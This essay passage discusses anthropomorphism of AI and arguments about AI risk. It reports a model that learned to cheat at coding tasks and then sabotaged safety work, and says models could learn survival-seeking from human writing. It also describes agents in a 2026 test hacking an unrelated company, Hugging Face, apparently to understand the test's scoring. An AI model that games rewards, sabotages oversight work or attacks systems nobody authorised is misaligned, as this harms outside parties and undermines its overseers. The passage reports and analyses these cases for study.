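This helps explain an odd result from 2025, when Anthropic researchers found that a model that learned to cheat at programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging work on AI safety. Cheating at programming has little to do with sabotage, except that the same kind of person might do both. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the other misbehaviour fell sharply. Someone who cheats with permission isn't necessarily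 dishonest. In this case, asking what kind of person would behave this way gave a useful prediction.

In other work from 2025, researchers looked for such characters inside models and found patterns of activity that corresponded to traits such as flattery and malice. When they strengthened one of these patterns, the model showed more of the trait. This shows that human words for character can refer to something real in a model, but not that the model feels malice as a person does.

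The persona research also weakens one of Zador and LeCun's arguments. They argue that AI has no survival instinct because it didn't evolve by natural selection. But AI learned from the writing of humans, who did evolve that way and who wrote a great deal about not wanting to die. They also wrote stories about computers that resist being switched off. A model that imitates this writing could learn to act as if it wanted to survive.

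An AI that plays a human character doesn't necessarily have a mind that works like a human one. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* distinguishes surface traits, such as getting angry or being slow at arithmetic, from the processes that give people their abilities. A machine might share the traits but not the processes, or the other way round.

In July 2026 Gurnee and co-authors reported finding structure like a "global workspace" in language models, which is evidence about their internal processes. The name comes from a theory of the human mind in which many specialised processes work separately, and a small amount of information at a time enters a shared space where all of them can use it. If language models share information in a similar way, they may resemble people more than critics of anthropomorphism expect. But the theory describes how information moves around a mind, not what the mind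 wants, so a kind person and a cruel one would both have a global workspace.

So comparing language models with people can suggest predictions, as it did with cheating, but researchers then have to test them. The comparison is probably least reliable where a model's situation is least like a person's, for example when developers run a thousand copies of it at once.

### An attack without malice

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that had nothing to do with the exercise. METR investigated and concluded in August that the agents seemed to have done it mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked.

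The agents don't appear to have hated anyone or wanted power over people, so Zador and LeCun were right that a machine needs no such drive. But they also concluded that robots would "remain under our command", and these agents attacked a target that nobody had authorised. Pinker's point that people test a technology before they rely on it is now less reassuring, because this harm happened during a test.

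Bostrom's account fits the incident better. The agents had a task, and breaking into a company's systems looked like a useful step towards doing well at it. They didn't have to be superintelligent or have a single fixed goal for this to happen. But this is only one incident, and it took place in a test of hacking skill, so it is weak evidence about how a model would behave in other settings, such as an office.

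Words such as "wanted" and "understand" also come from descriptions of people. They are hard to avoid, and they are useful here for describing the purpose of an attack, because an agent that attacks to learn about scoring will probably respond to different safeguards from one that attacks to steal. But it would be a mistake to assume that the agents also felt curious or guilty.

### Too much trust as well as too much fear

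People who see human qualities in AI often come to trust it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review the dangers in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* and sort 21 concerns into five groups: people's knowledge, their emotions, their control over their own decisions, moral norms, and society and its institutions.

*Linguistic pareidolia* is a proposed term for seeing a human-like mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. People have always dealt with language from other people, so it is hard to read "I understand how you feel" without imagining someone who understands. Even the phrase "ChatGPT says" may encourage this a little, because the verb suggests a speaker who means something. One explanation for the habit is that this kind of error once helped animals survive, since an animal that mistakes a rustling bush for a predator loses very little but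 may die if it makes the opposite mistake.

Freire and colleagues want people to separate what an AI system does from the abilities attributed to it, and to judge each ability by the evidence for it. They don't claim that every description of AI in human terms is wrong. Their approach would rule out inferring from a chatbot's kind words that it cares about a user, or from one sinister message that it is plotting.

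Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, object to how companies and regulators use such warnings. They accept that AI designed to seem caring can exploit people, especially children and people in crisis. But they think institutions now treat anyone with a long or close relationship with a chatbot as confused, without first finding out what that person believes. OpenAI's retirement of its model GPT-4o in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, and many people protested. According to Bye and Kuhlmann, critics treated these protests as proof of unhealthy dependence rather than as evidence of what the users had lost. They think such judgements most affect neurodivergent people, many of whom understand what a chatbot is.

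Bye and Kuhlmann are right that attachment and false belief are different. A person can miss a chatbot without thinking it had feelings, just as someone can be upset when a favourite café closes. Researchers who want to show that users are mistaken should therefore ask them what they think the system is. But users have special authority only about their own experience. Someone who says that talking to a chatbot helped them is probably the best judge of that, but has no special authority on whether the chatbot wanted to help. Bye and Kuhlmann deliberately leave that question open.
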